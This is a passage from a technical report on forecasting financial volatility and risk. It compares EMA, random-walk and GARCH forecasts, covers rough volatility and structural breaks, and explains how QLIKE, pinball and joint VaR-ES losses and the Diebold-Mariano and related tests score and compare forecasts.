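Taylor's method gives falls more weight than rises because share prices become more volatile after bad news. An ordinary EMA can't do this, because squaring a return removes its sign.

After the 3% fall in the earlier example, the RiskMetrics EMA raised its variance forecast from 1 to 1.48, a volatility of 1.22%. It would have done the same after a 3% rise. If the correct weight on the squared return were 0.10 after a fall and 0.02 after a rise, with the weight on the old forecast still at 0.94, the EMA's forecast would be too low after the fall, when the correct volatility would be 1.36%, and too high after the rise, when it would be 1.06%.

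Muth's theorem shows only that the EMA makes the best use of the past values of one series, and the sign of the return is information from outside that series. Unlike the lack of a normal level, leaving out the sign affects even a one-day forecast. A model that includes it therefore has a real chance of beating both simple rules on shares. The case is weaker for exchange rates, since a fall in one currency is a rise in the other.

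### Rough volatility

All of these objections apply to the random-walk rule as well as the EMA. Research on rough volatility casts doubt on the random-walk rule even when the estimate of risk is very precise. The rule appears safe in that case because Muth's formula gives an alpha close to one.

Gatheral, Jaisson and Rosenbaum (2014), in *Volatility is rough*, measure how the typical change in log volatility grows with the time between measurements. In an ordinary random walk, it grows with the square root of time, so changes over 100 days are typically ten times as large as changes over one day. They find that it grows much more slowly, as time raised to the power H, the Hurst exponent. For the S&P 500 from 2000 to 2014, H is about 0.14, so changes over 100 days are typically less than twice as large as daily ones. H is 0.125 for German share-index futures and 0.082 for German government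 bond futures. *(In)Efficient Market States and Rough Volatility Detected via Grunwald-Letnikov Fractional Derivative* (2026) reports values mostly between 0.05 and 0.15 across a range of indices.

If volatility moves a lot each day but changes little over longer periods, many of its moves must soon reverse. Gatheral and colleagues model log volatility as fractional Brownian motion, a generalised random walk in which successive changes can be correlated. At an H of 0.14, the correlation between one day's change and the next is −0.39. On average, 39% of today's rise in log volatility disappears tomorrow, whereas the random-walk forecast retains all of it. Allowing for this one correlation would cut the forecast's mean squared error by about 15%, even if volatility were measured perfectly.

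The pattern closely resembles Muth's model, in which noise also makes successive changes partly cancel out. In that model, a correlation of −0.39 corresponds to a q of 0.54 and an alpha of 0.51. So an EMA of log volatility that gives about half the weight to the latest day should forecast rough volatility well one day ahead.

This resemblance also makes it hard to know whether the roughness is real or an artefact of estimation error, a possibility that *Rough volatility* (2022) examines. If log volatility followed an ordinary random walk and q were 0.1, measured changes over 30 days would be only about 1.5 times as large as daily ones, just as they would be with an H of 0.13. Gatheral and colleagues test their method on simulated data with a true H of 0.14 and estimate 0.16 from one-hour windows and 0.18 from full trading days, so the method makes volatility look slightly smoother than it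 is. But the simulation assumes rough volatility, so it doesn't rule out a smoother process measured with larger errors.

If the reversals come from estimation error, a better estimator will remove them and the best alpha will approach one, where the moving average becomes the random-walk rule. If volatility really is rough, the best alpha will stay near one half however good the estimator becomes.

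Roughness also affects longer forecasts. In the formula that Gatheral and colleagues use, the weight on past log variance declines as a power of its age, and a longer horizon puts relatively more weight on older data. On the S&P 500, the formula's mean squared error is 31.3% of the variance of the series at one day ahead, compared with 31.4% for HAR, and 60.6% at 20 days, compared with 65.6% for HAR. Their comparison doesn't include either of the simple rules.

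Gatheral and colleagues also argue that volatility has no long memory in the strict sense. They find that standard tests detect long memory even in data simulated from their model, which has none. *Forecasting with fractional Brownian motion* (2021) also finds a low H for the S&P 500, mostly between 0.05 and 0.25, but allows that the slow decay of correlations may in some cases justify an H above one half, which would mean long memory. The disagreement arises partly because fractional Brownian motion uses H to describe both daily jaggedness and long-run dependence. *Memory, Roughness, and Information Persistence in Financial Markets* (2026) treats these as separate properties that volatility can have at the same time.

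### The right variance from the wrong model

Muth's conditions don't hold exactly for any financial series, but an EMA can still estimate today's variance well. Daniel Nelson explained why in 1992. He studied misspecified GARCH-family models, whose equations are wrong, in a setting where the true variance moves without jumps. Under fairly general conditions, their estimates come ever closer to the true current variance as returns are measured over shorter intervals.

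Muth's formula shows roughly how this works for an EMA. Suppose the interval between returns shrinks to a quarter of its length. The variance has less time to move between returns, but each squared return is as noisy as before relative to its size, so q also falls to a quarter. When q is small, the best alpha is close to its square root, so the best alpha halves. The EMA now averages about twice as many returns, which reduces the noise, and they cover half as much time, which reduces the lag. The typical error falls by about 30%.

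The random-walk rule gets no such benefit when its input is a single squared return. It doesn't average, so its error stays at about 140% of the true variance however short the interval is. The rule benefits only if the estimator it uses does the averaging, as realised variance does.

However, Nelson and Dean Foster showed in 1995 that a misspecified model can track current variance well and still forecast very badly over medium and long horizons. To forecast well, it must also correctly describe how variance tends to drift and how much it fluctuates. Both simple rules assume that variance has no drift. In the sterling example, that assumption changed the variance forecast by about 2% at one day and by more than 60% at day 25.

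## Why more elaborate models gain little in practice

The EMA is a special case of the GARCH(1,1) model, so a forecaster who knew the best coefficients would never do worse with GARCH on average. Models that use the sign of the return, or several averages of past risk, have a similar advantage in theory. In practice, these models often forecast only slightly better than the EMA, and sometimes worse. One reason is that forecasters have to estimate the coefficients from limited data, and the market may change afterwards. Another is that the outcomes they use to judge forecasts are so noisy that real gains are hard to see.

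### The cost of estimating coefficients

A model with more coefficients can follow the data more closely. This reduces bias, the part of the error that would remain even with unlimited data. But each coefficient is estimated with some random error, which carries over into the forecast. In a linear regression fitted to n observations, each coefficient adds about 1/n of the noise variance to the forecast's expected squared error. An extra coefficient improves the forecast only if it reduces the squared bias by more than that.

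Estimating three coefficients from 1,000 days of data adds an error equal to 0.3% of the noise variance. With squared daily returns, the possible gain is also small. In the earlier example of a slowly moving variance, the EMA's error in forecasting the true variance was equal to only about 6% of the noise variance, and even a perfect forecast couldn't remove more than that. The estimation error would therefore offset about a twentieth of the largest possible gain, or almost a fifth with 250 days of data.

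A wrong model can forecast better than the right one. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, point out that leaving out a variable whose true coefficient is small but not zero can make forecasts more accurate. An EMA with a decay factor of 0.94 fixes every coefficient in advance, so it has no estimation error. It is biased if 0.94 is the wrong value, but studies of the decay factor found that accuracy changes little near the best value.

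GARCH's main advantage over the EMA is its long-run variance, but this is also the part of the model that the data determine least well. In *Answering the Skeptics*, Andersen and Bollerslev (1998) fitted GARCH(1,1) to five years of daily returns on the German mark against the dollar. They estimated the coefficient on the previous variance at 0.898, with a standard error of 0.023. Raising it by one standard error, with the other coefficients unchanged, would change a typical next-day variance forecast by about 2% but triple the long-run variance that the model implies. Errors in the other coefficients usually offset part of this effect.

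Forecasters face a similar trade-off when they decide how much history to use. More data reduces random error, but older data may come from a market that no longer exists. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, derive a formula for a series whose level has shifted once. If the forecast is a weighted average of past observations, its expected squared error, as a multiple of the noise variance, is

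1 + d²W² + (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

where d is the size of the shift in standard deviations of the noise, the w's are the weights, and W is the total weight on observations from before the shift. The 1 is the noise in the next observation, which no forecast can remove. The second term is the squared bias from old data, and the sum of squared weights is the cost of averaging too few observations.

The table applies this formula to 100 days of data in which the level shifted five days ago. It leaves out the unavoidable 1.

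| Forecast | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 100 days | 0.24 | 0.91 | 3.62 |
| EMA with a decay factor of 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 2.18 |
| Average of the five days since the shift | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Random-walk rule | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Best possible weights | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

After the small shift, the EMA beats the average of the five new days, even though that average is unbiased and the EMA still gives most of its weight to old data. But the EMA does far worse than a forecaster who knew when the shift happened if the shift is large.

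When the variance doubles, the mean of squared daily returns rises by only about 0.7 standard deviations of the noise before the change. For realised variance computed from 78 ideal five-minute returns, the rise is about 6 standard deviations. With realised variance, the EMA's figure would be about 19, while the random-walk rule's would still be 1.00.

Forecasters can't calculate the best possible weights in practice because these depend on the date and size of the shift. Pesaran and colleagues find that estimates of the date and size are often so imprecise that using them makes forecasts worse. When they forecast economic growth in nine industrial countries from 1994 to 2009, methods that relied on estimated shift dates did poorly. The largest improvements over equal weights came from weights averaged over all possible dates.

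### When the normal level moves

Castle and colleagues argue that location shifts, which are lasting changes in the average of a series, are the main cause of serious forecast failure in economics. Leaving out a relevant variable makes forecasts less precise, but if the economy doesn't change, they are no worse than the model's past fit would suggest. A location shift can make even a previously perfect model wrong in the same direction period after period, because its forecasts keep returning to the old average.

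A GARCH model's constant fixes its long-run variance, so its forecasts become biased if the true long-run variance changes. In the RiskMetrics model of sterling, the long-run variance was about 0.41. Suppose that the true constant doubles, raising the long-run variance to 0.81, but the forecaster keeps the old coefficients. Recent squared returns raise the next-day forecasts, but the old constant limits the increase. These forecasts settle at an average of about 0.69, which is 15% too low, until the forecaster refits the model. Forecasts for 60 days ahead average about 0.44, just over half the true value. An EMA's forecasts average 0.81 at both horizons once data from before the change carry negligible weight.

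Castle and colleagues test several forecasting methods on UK economic growth between 2008 and early 2011, a period that includes a deep recession. An autoregression, which predicts growth from its own past values, overestimated annual growth by 1.13 percentage points on average. The random-walk rule reduced this to 0.11 points, but its individual errors were erratic, so its root mean squared error was 1.61 points, hardly better than the autoregression's 1.65. Adding the autoregression's latest error to its next forecast lowered the root mean squared error to 0.98 points. This correction adjusts the forecasts to a new level of growth while keeping the model's estimates of short-term movements.

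Adaptability also reduces accuracy when nothing shifts. UK unemployment had no clear location shift from 2009 to 2014, and the best model's root mean squared error over that period was 0.79 points, compared with 1.00 for the random-walk rule. *Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-correction Systems* (Hendry, 2005) describes the same trade-off, in which bias falls but variance rises. These tests use economic data and don't include an EMA, although Castle and colleagues describe it as relatively robust to location shifts.

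### Breaks that turn GARCH into an EMA

Refitting GARCH after a shift doesn't fully solve the problem, because the new sample usually contains data from both before and after the shift. Hillebrand (2003), in *Overlaying Time Scales and Persistence Estimation in GARCH(1,1) Models*, shows that fitting one GARCH model to such a sample gives estimates of a and b, the coefficients on the last squared return and the last variance, that add up to almost one.

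Suppose volatility is low for several years and then high for several years. The average over the whole sample lies between the two levels, so variance stays below it in the calm years and above it in the turbulent years. A model with a single long-run level can reproduce this only if departures from that level last a very long time, which requires a + b to be close to one. The high estimate of a + b then reflects a change in the normal level rather than a slow return to it.

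In one of Hillebrand's simulations, each series has 4,200 days, and annual volatility jumps from 13% to 20% after day 2,800, which is quite an ordinary change. The true sum of a and b is 0.85 throughout, so half of any departure from the current normal level disappears in about four days. But this single jump raises the estimated sum to an average of 0.972 across 10,000 simulated series, which implies a half-life of about 24 days.

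When Hillebrand instead made the coefficient on the squared return large and let it vary, the estimated sum stayed close to the true one, so not every change has this effect. But *Neglecting parameter changes in GARCH models* (2005) confirms that unmodelled changes generally push the sum towards one. Real data look similar to the simulations with a jump. For the Dow Jones index from 1985 to 2001, Hillebrand estimates a sum of 0.986, which implies a half-life of about 50 days. After removing the slow movement that GARCH captures, he finds a much faster one, with a time scale of 5 to 10 days.

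An estimated sum near one is therefore weak evidence that risk lacks a normal level. But it helps explain why GARCH and the EMA often perform similarly, because the shifts that make GARCH's long-run level inaccurate also make the fitted model behave more like the EMA.

Stărică (2003), in *Is GARCH(1,1) as good a model…?*, compared GARCH with simple smoothing on 2,000 daily S&P 500 returns from 1995 to 2003, which the Nobel committee had used to illustrate GARCH when it awarded the 2003 economics prize. The fitted GARCH coefficients α and β summed to 0.996, and an EMA fitted to the same returns had a decay factor of 0.935, close to the RiskMetrics value. Stărică found no statistically significant difference between the two methods for next-day volatility. The evidence is mainly that neither method left detectable volatility clustering after returns were divided by their estimated volatility,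 which is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of forecast errors on new data.

The difference at long horizons was much clearer. GARCH's long-run variance is its constant divided by 1 − a − b, so when a + b is close to one, a small change in either coefficient has a large effect. Stărică reports an implied long-run volatility of 35% a year, compared with an actual 19% for the sample. The Nobel committee's slightly different coefficients imply about 22% and fit the data almost equally well. For forecasts one year ahead, GARCH's mean squared error was more than four times that of a forecast based on historical volatility.

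*Why does the GARCH(1,1) model fail…?* extends the analysis to twelve samples of index returns from nine countries, since one index over eight years can't show how often GARCH misjudges the long-run level. Samples whose average variance changed more also had estimated sums of the ARCH and GARCH coefficients closer to one.

### How adaptation goes wrong

The simple rules adapt to a new level only after it has appeared in the data. In the earlier example of a crisis that raised the daily variance from 1 to 9, the RiskMetrics EMA's forecast averages only 3.1 after five days, which implies a volatility of 1.8% when the true figure is 3%. A bank that relied on this forecast would hold far too little capital in the first week of the crisis.

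The opposite error follows when the crisis ends. If the variance drops back from 9 to 1 after the EMA has fully adjusted, the forecast is still about 2.25 after 30 trading days. It takes 71 days to come within 10% of the true value. GARCH can do better if its normal level is still correct, because its forecast moves back toward that level.

The random-walk rule avoids most of this delay when it has a precise daily estimate, but it doesn't distinguish a lasting shift from a single unusual day. Castle and colleagues make the same point about breaks and measurement errors in economic data. With only one new observation, the two look identical, but a forecaster should follow a real shift and ignore an error. The random-walk rule always moves the forecast all the way to the new estimate, while the RiskMetrics EMA moves it only 6% of the way on the first day. More elaborate models can improve on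 these fixed responses only if something else in the data, such as the sign of the return or prices within the day, helps distinguish the two cases.

### Noise that hides real gains

Estimation error and structural change reduce the accuracy of more elaborate models, which makes the simple rules competitive. Noise in the outcome, by contrast, can make a better forecast look almost the same as an EMA forecast even though the difference in accuracy is real.

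In the 1990s many researchers doubted that GARCH was useful because its forecasts did poorly in a common test. The test regressed squared returns on the forecasts and reported R², the share of the variation in squared returns that the forecasts explained. Andersen and Bollerslev list earlier studies with an R² of 3.9% for weekly returns on the S&P 100 and 2.4% for daily returns on the German mark. They replied to the sceptics that even a perfect GARCH forecast would have a low R².

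The reason follows from the GARCH formula. Let v be the surprise in the squared return, r² − h, where h is the forecast variance. If the model is exactly true, nobody can predict v, and the formula becomes

hₜ₊₁ = c + (a + b)hₜ + a vₜ

The variance of the forecasts is then a² / (1 − (a + b)²) times the variance of the surprises. Squared returns vary because of both, so the share that the forecasts explain is

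R² = a² / (1 − b² − 2ab)

The sterling model, with a = 0.0828 and b = 0.881, can explain about 9% of the variance of daily squared returns. The other 91% comes from the randomness of each day's return, which no better choice of coefficients could explain.

Andersen and Bollerslev also show that R² can't exceed one divided by the kurtosis of standardized returns (returns divided by their true volatility). Kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. The normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, which limits R² to one third, and heavier tails lower the limit further. Conrad and Kleen (2016) extend this result to GARCH models in which the long-run level of volatility changes over time.

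The formula applies only if squared returns have a finite variance. An EMA, where a + b = 1, fails this condition, and the formula would give it an R² of 100% whatever the value of alpha, which is nonsense. Stărică's coefficients for the S&P 500 also fail the condition if scaled returns are normal. R² should still be low in such cases, but the formula can't be used to calculate it.

Realised variance allows a fairer test of forecasts. Andersen and Bollerslev used their GARCH models of the mark and the yen to forecast the variance on each of the next 260 weekdays, then measured each day's variance from returns over progressively shorter intervals. They also simulated a million days from a model in which the GARCH forecasts were close to the best possible, to see what R² such forecasts should achieve.

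| Returns used to measure the outcome | Mark, actual R² | Mark, simulated R² | Yen, actual R² | Yen, simulated R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 4.7% | 6.3% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Eight-hour | 13.3% | 15.1% | 9.5% | 19.8% |
| Hourly | 33.1% | 38.3% | 23.7% | 41.9% |
| Five-minute | 47.9% | 48.3% | 39.2% | 48.8% |

The forecasts were the same in every row, so the more than tenfold rise in R² came only from the change in how the outcome was measured. With perfect measurement, the simulated R² would be 49.5% for both currencies, so five-minute returns remove nearly all of the measurement error. The yen's results fall short of the simulation partly because of a few very large moves. Without the two most volatile days, its R² rises from 39.2% to 45.6%.

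The same noise makes it hard to tell which forecasts are better. In the simulation, GARCH had a mean squared error of 0.084 against the true variance but 1.221 against the squared return. If another model's true error were 25% larger, at 0.105, it would look only 1.7% worse against squared returns, a difference that a year or two of data could easily fail to show. Variance estimated from five-minute returns has a measurement error of about 0.004, so against that estimate the other model would look 24% worse.

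Noise in the measured outcome can also change which forecast appears most accurate. In *Volatility forecasting for risk management*, Brooks and Persand (2003) compare models of UK shares, bonds and commodities, and find that the models' relative accuracy depends heavily on the measure used to judge them. For horizons longer than a day, they measure the outcome both by the squared return over the whole period and by the sum of squared daily returns, which is less noisy.

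Measuring the outcome more accurately does not improve the forecast itself. Andersen and Bollerslev still used daily returns both to fit GARCH and to forecast with it, so their forecasts became no more accurate. Using realised variance as an input can improve forecasts, as the earlier comparison of alphas showed. It can also reduce estimation error, because less noisy data determine the coefficients more precisely.

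Their results show that GARCH forecasts contain a lot of information about volatility, but they didn't test GARCH against an EMA. R² is also a poor way to compare the two. The regression fits an intercept and slope, so a forecast that was always twice the true variance would get the same R² as one that was exactly right.

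## How risk forecasts are scored and compared

Researchers usually compare risk forecasts with a loss function rather than R². A loss function turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty, and the forecast with the lower average penalty ranks higher. Variance, VaR and ES each need a different loss, and an unsuitable one can make a bad forecast score better than a perfect one.

### Two losses for variance forecasts

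Let x be the measured variance of a day, usually its realised variance, and f the forecast. The two most common losses are

squared error = (x − f)²

QLIKE = x/f − ln(x/f) − 1

Squared error and QLIKE are both zero when the forecast equals the outcome. Squared error depends on the difference between the two, and QLIKE on their ratio. QLIKE is named after quasi-likelihood because it ranks forecasts the same way as the likelihood of normally distributed returns.

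Squared error and QLIKE can rank the same two forecasts differently. If the outcome is 1, a forecast of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 and a forecast of 2 has a squared error of 1, so the low forecast scores better. Under QLIKE the high forecast scores better, with a loss of 0.19 against 0.31 for the low one. A risk manager may well prefer QLIKE because it penalizes the low forecast more, and underestimating risk is usually the more dangerous mistake.

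QLIKE and squared error weight calm and turbulent days differently. If a variance forecast is half the outcome, QLIKE is 0.31 whether the outcome is 1 on a calm day or 9 in a crisis. The squared error is 0.25 on the calm day and 20.25 in the crisis, 81 times as much, so a few weeks of crisis can decide a ten-year comparison based on squared error.

### Ranking forecasts when the outcome is noisy

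Many researchers have tried to limit the influence of extreme days by using other losses, such as the absolute error or the squared difference between volatilities. Patton (2007), in *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies*, shows that these losses can lead them to choose the wrong forecast because x is only a proxy for the true variance. Patton calls a loss robust if it ranks any two forecasts in the same order, on average, whether x is the true variance or a noisy proxy that is right on average.

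Squared error is robust because noise in x adds the same amount to every forecast's expected loss, so it doesn't affect the ranking. If v is the true variance, the expected squared error is (v − f)² plus the variance of the noise. QLIKE is robust because the only term that contains both the outcome and the forecast is x/f, whose expected value is v/f however noisy x is.

The squared difference between volatilities, (√x − √f)², is not robust. If x is the squared daily return, √x is the absolute return, which averages only 0.80 times the true volatility when returns are normal. The forecast with the lowest expected loss is therefore 0.80², or 0.64, times the true variance, so understating the variance by 36% scores better on average than forecasting it exactly.

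The table lists several loss functions and, for each, the forecast with the lowest expected loss, written as a multiple of the true variance. The multiples are calculated for normally distributed returns whose variance is constant within each day.

| Loss | Outcome: squared daily return | Outcome: realised variance, 78 returns |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QLIKE | 1.00 | 1.00 |
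| Squared error of volatilities | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| Squared error of log variances | 0.28 | 0.99 |
| Absolute error | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| Absolute proportional error | 2.37 | 1.02 |
| Squared proportional error | 3.00 | 1.03 |

Patton examined nine losses from earlier studies and found that only squared error and QLIKE rank forecasts the same way, on average, with a noisy but unbiased proxy as with the true variance. This helps explain why so many of those studies found that the best model changed with the loss. A precise proxy built from five-minute prices removes most of the distortion in the other losses' rankings, but reliable five-minute prices don't exist for every asset.

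There are infinitely many other robust losses. Each must be linear in x, apart from a term that doesn't involve the forecast, so that only the average of x matters. Patton proves that squared error is the only robust loss that depends solely on the difference between outcome and forecast, and that QLIKE is the only one that depends solely on their ratio.

Robustness protects against noise in the proxy but not against bias. For example, realised variance that leaves out the overnight move on average understates risk over the full 24 hours, so both losses would favour forecasts that are too low.

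Robust losses can also disagree when neither forecast is perfect. Patton compared the RiskMetrics EMA with a plain average of the latest 60 squared returns, using 2,500 days of IBM share prices up to 2003. The EMA scored better on QLIKE, and the difference was significant at the 5% level when the forecasts were scored against realised variance. The plain average scored better on squared error, though not significantly. *Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions* (Reschenhofer, Mangat and Stark, 2020) shows that two robust losses can produce completely contradictory rankings.

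*Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (Brini, 2026) reports a similar conflict. Foundation models are neural networks pretrained on many time series, which can forecast a new series without training on it. Several of them have a lower squared error than a HAR model of log variance but a higher QLIKE, because they forecast lower variances. The choice of loss therefore partly determines which model ranks best, so it is better to report both losses and explain any disagreement.

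### How QLIKE can rig a contest against the random-walk rule

QLIKE is a sound loss, but it makes the random-walk rule look unreasonably bad when the rule's input is the squared daily return. Suppose the market's daily volatility is 1% and one day's return is 0.05%. The random-walk rule then uses the squared return, 0.0025, as its variance forecast for the next day. If the next day's realised variance is 1, the ratio of outcome to forecast is 400, and QLIKE is 400 − ln 400 − 1, or about 393. The squared error is only about 1. A RiskMetrics EMA whose previous forecast was 1 would forecast 0.94 and have a QLIKE of about 0.002.

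With normal returns, the market would move by less than 0.05% on about 4% of days, or roughly ten days a year. Over 1,000 days, the return closest to zero is typically about 0.001%. The forecast based on that return has a loss of about a million, which adds 1,000 to the average daily loss. In theory, the rule's expected loss is infinite. Its average loss in any real sample depends mostly on how close the smallest return is to zero, and it is also infinite if the price ever closes unchanged.

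Almost any model can beat this baseline under QLIKE, so beating it is not evidence that the model is good. Setting a minimum forecast would avoid infinite losses, but the baseline's score would then depend mainly on the chosen minimum.

The random-walk rule avoids this problem when it uses realised variance, because the sum of 78 squared returns is almost never close to zero. If the true variance is constant and returns are normal, the rule's expected QLIKE against the true variance is about 0.013.

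### Scoring Value-at-Risk

VaR is a quantile, and researchers score quantile forecasts with pinball loss. If y is the day's return, q is the VaR forecast and θ is the chosen probability,

pinball loss = θ(y − q) if y is at or above q

pinball loss = (1 − θ)(q − y) if y is below q

At the 5% level, the penalty is 0.05 for a return one percentage point above the VaR forecast and 0.95 for a return one point below it. Lowering the forecast slightly therefore raises the penalty by 0.05 per point of change on days when the return is above the forecast, and reduces it by 0.95 per point on days when the return is below. These effects balance when 5% of returns are below the forecast, which is the definition of the 5% VaR.

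For example, the five worst returns of the 100-day portfolio from the beginning of the report were −4.0%, −3.1%, −2.6%, −2.3% and −2.0%, and its VaR was −2.0%. Moving the forecast to −3.0% would reduce the total loss on those five days by 2.65, from 3.80 to 1.15. But it would add 0.05 on each of the other 95 days, or 4.75 in total. The more cautious forecast is therefore worse, with a total loss 2.10 higher.

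Pinball loss doesn't require a proxy, because it scores the forecast against the return itself. But most of the information about a 5% VaR comes from the one day in 20 when the return falls below it, so comparisons need long samples.

### Why Expected Shortfall has no loss of its own

Statisticians call a quantity elicitable if some loss function has its lowest expected value only at the true value of that quantity. The mean is elicitable through squared error, and a quantile through pinball loss. Expected shortfall (ES) is not elicitable, so no loss function can correctly rank forecasts of ES alone.

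Suppose portfolio A always loses exactly 2%, while portfolio B loses 4% with a probability of 2.5% and otherwise loses nothing. Expected shortfall (ES), defined here as the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, is −2% for both portfolios, because half of B's worst 5% consists of 4% losses and the other half of zeros.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether a bank holds portfolio A or B. If there were a loss function under which the correct ES forecast always had the lowest expected loss, a forecast of −2% would have the lowest expected loss for both A and B. It would also have the lowest expected loss for the coin toss, because that expected loss is the average of the other two. But the coin toss gives a 1.25% chance of losing 4% and a 50% chance of losing 2%, so the worst 5% of outcomes averages −2.5%, which is the correct ES. The wrong forecast would have the lowest expected loss, so no such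 loss function can exist.

This result raised some doubt about whether ES forecasts could be tested. In *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (2015), Fissler and Ziegel proved that VaR and ES are elicitable as a pair. They note that variance, similarly, is elicitable only together with the mean. Squared error and QLIKE avoid this problem because analysts treat the mean daily return as zero, which makes variance the mean of squared returns.

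Adding VaR helps because ES is the mean of the returns beyond VaR, and a mean can be scored. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) describes a two-step method based on this idea. The analyst first scores VaR with its own loss function, then holds VaR fixed and scores ES by squared error.

The joint VaR-ES loss does both at once. Fissler and Ziegel derived a whole family of such losses, and Gatta and colleagues use one of the most common. It is simplest when VaR and ES are written as positive losses, V and S:

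joint loss = z/S + ln S

z = V + (the amount by which the day's loss exceeds V) / θ

The same portfolio has a VaR of 2.0% and an ES of 2.8%. After a 1% fall, z is 2.0 and the joint loss is 1.74. After a 4% fall, z is 2.0 + 2.0/0.05 = 42, and the joint loss is 16.03. Over all 100 days, the average of z is exactly 2.8, so the average joint loss is 2.8/S + ln S. This is lowest, at 2.030, when S is the correct ES of 2.8. The normal formula's ES of 2.48% gives 2.037.

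The VaR forecast that minimises the average of z also minimises average pinball loss. For a given VaR, the formula scores ES as QLIKE scores variance, with z as the outcome. It therefore has a similar weakness, since an ES forecast close to zero can have a very large loss.

*Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) points out that this approach can compare only joint forecasts of VaR and ES. A model with a better ES forecast can still score worse overall because its VaR forecast is worse. An analyst can isolate the ES forecasts by giving both models the same VaR.

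### Skill scores and weak baselines

Average losses are hard to interpret by themselves, so researchers often report a skill score:

skill score = 1 − (average loss of the new forecast) / (average loss of the baseline)

A score of 10% means the new forecast's loss is 10% lower than the baseline's. Zero means the two losses are equal, and a negative score means the new forecast is worse.

A skill score depends as much on the baseline as on the new model. In *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (Upadhyay, 2026), a foundation model called Moirai 2.0 forecasts the five-minute volatility of Nasdaq-100 futures with 0.971 times the QLIKE of HAR, a skill score of 2.9%. This met the study's preregistered standard for beating HAR. But the model's input was returns divided by an EMA of past volatility, and that EMA alone has a skill score of 4.5% against HAR. Moirai's skill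 score against the EMA is −1.6%, with a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, so its apparent skill came from the EMA and the neural network made the forecast slightly worse.

Using the random-walk rule on squared returns as the baseline can inflate a skill score much further. If one very small return raises the rule's average QLIKE to 50, a mediocre model with an average of 0.50 has a skill score of 99%.

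A skill score also needs a loss that is zero for a perfect forecast. Some papers write QLIKE as ln f + x/f, which ranks forecasts in the same order but can be negative. If the outcome is 1 and the forecasts are 0.5 and 2, the second forecast's skill score relative to the first is 37% with the version of QLIKE that has this zero, but 9% with the shorter version. If the analyst records returns as decimals instead of percentages, the shorter version gives −1.4%, although only the units have changed.

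A skill score based on the joint VaR-ES loss also changes with the units, because the loss contains ln S. The difference between average losses is safer to report because it doesn't depend on the units.

### Testing whether a difference is more than luck

A lower average loss may be luck, especially when a few days account for most of it. The standard check is a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. It needs only the two series of losses, and the calculation has four steps:

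1. For each day, subtract the baseline's loss from the new forecast's loss to get d.
2. Average d over all n days.
3. Estimate the standard error of that average. If the daily differences are independent, it is their standard deviation divided by √n.
4. Divide the average by its standard error.

If the two forecasts are equally accurate, the result approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples. A value below −1.96 is evidence at the 5% level that the new forecast is better, and a value above 1.96 is evidence that it is worse.

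Suppose the average QLIKE over 1,000 days is 0.28 for a new model and 0.30 for an EMA, and the daily differences have a standard deviation of 0.40. The standard error is 0.0126 and the statistic is −1.58, so the model's skill score of 6.7% could easily be due to chance. With the same average difference, the statistic would take about 1,540 days, or six years, to reach −1.96.

Loss differences are often correlated from day to day, because a model that does badly in one week of a crisis may do badly in the next. The standard error has to account for this correlation. If the correlation in the example is 0.2 between neighbouring days and declines geometrically as the days get further apart, the statistic shrinks to −1.29.

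The correlation is stronger for forecasts several days ahead because their outcome periods overlap. The usual correction can then fail. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) show in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* that the estimated variance of the average is often negative in samples of realistic size, so the standard error can't be calculated.

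### When the baseline is a special case of the new model

The Diebold-Mariano test has another problem when the baseline is a special case of the new model, or "nested" in it. For example, the random-walk rule is nested in AR(1), and the EMA is nested in GARCH(1,1).

If the baseline is correct and the larger model's coefficients are known exactly, the two forecasts are identical, so every loss difference and its standard error are zero. In practice the coefficients are estimated, and the forecasts differ slightly only because of the estimation error. As a result, the test statistic does not follow a normal distribution and tends to favour the baseline.

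Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, correct for this when the loss is squared error. Let e₁ be the baseline's error, e₂ the larger model's error, and g the gap between their forecasts, f₁ − f₂. Then

e₁² − e₂² = −2e₁g − g²

If the baseline is correct, nothing in the larger model can predict e₁, so the first term on the right averages about zero. The second term, −g², is never positive. The larger model should therefore have the higher squared error, even though its extra coefficients do no harm in principle. Clark and West add g² back and test whether the average of e₁² − e₂² + g² is above zero.

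In 48 sets of one-step forecast simulations, a test that should wrongly reject the baseline 10% of the time did so about 8% of the time with this correction and less than 1% of the time without it. The uncorrected test would therefore also miss many real improvements.

However, the corrected test can favour a model that forecast worse. Suppose the baseline's mean squared error is 1.000, the larger model's is 1.002, and the average of g² is 0.010. The larger model forecast worse, but the adjusted difference is 0.008 in its favour. With enough data, the Clark-West test would find this difference significant, which would mean that the larger model contains useful information and would forecast better if its coefficients were known. A bank that has to estimate them would still do better with the baseline.

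Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, ask whether a larger model improves forecasts when its coefficients have to be estimated. They test the whole forecasting method, which includes the model, the estimation procedure and the amount of past data used. The forecaster re-estimates the coefficients on a window of limited length, so estimation error never disappears, however long the test period. The test can therefore favour a simple but wrong model over a correct one. It can also compare nested models.

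In its simplest form, the Giacomini-White test uses the same statistic as the Diebold-Mariano test. A conditional version tests whether information available today predicts which forecast will be more accurate tomorrow. For example, an analyst could regress each day's loss difference on the previous day's loss difference or volatility. GARCH and an EMA might be equally accurate overall, even if GARCH is reliably better after a crisis. The conditional test could detect this pattern, and a forecaster could use it to decide when to switch models.

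The null hypothesis of the conditional test is that two methods have equal expected accuracy in every situation. *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* argues that this can't be true of methods estimated on a moving window. If so, a rejection may only confirm that the methods differ, without showing that either is better overall.

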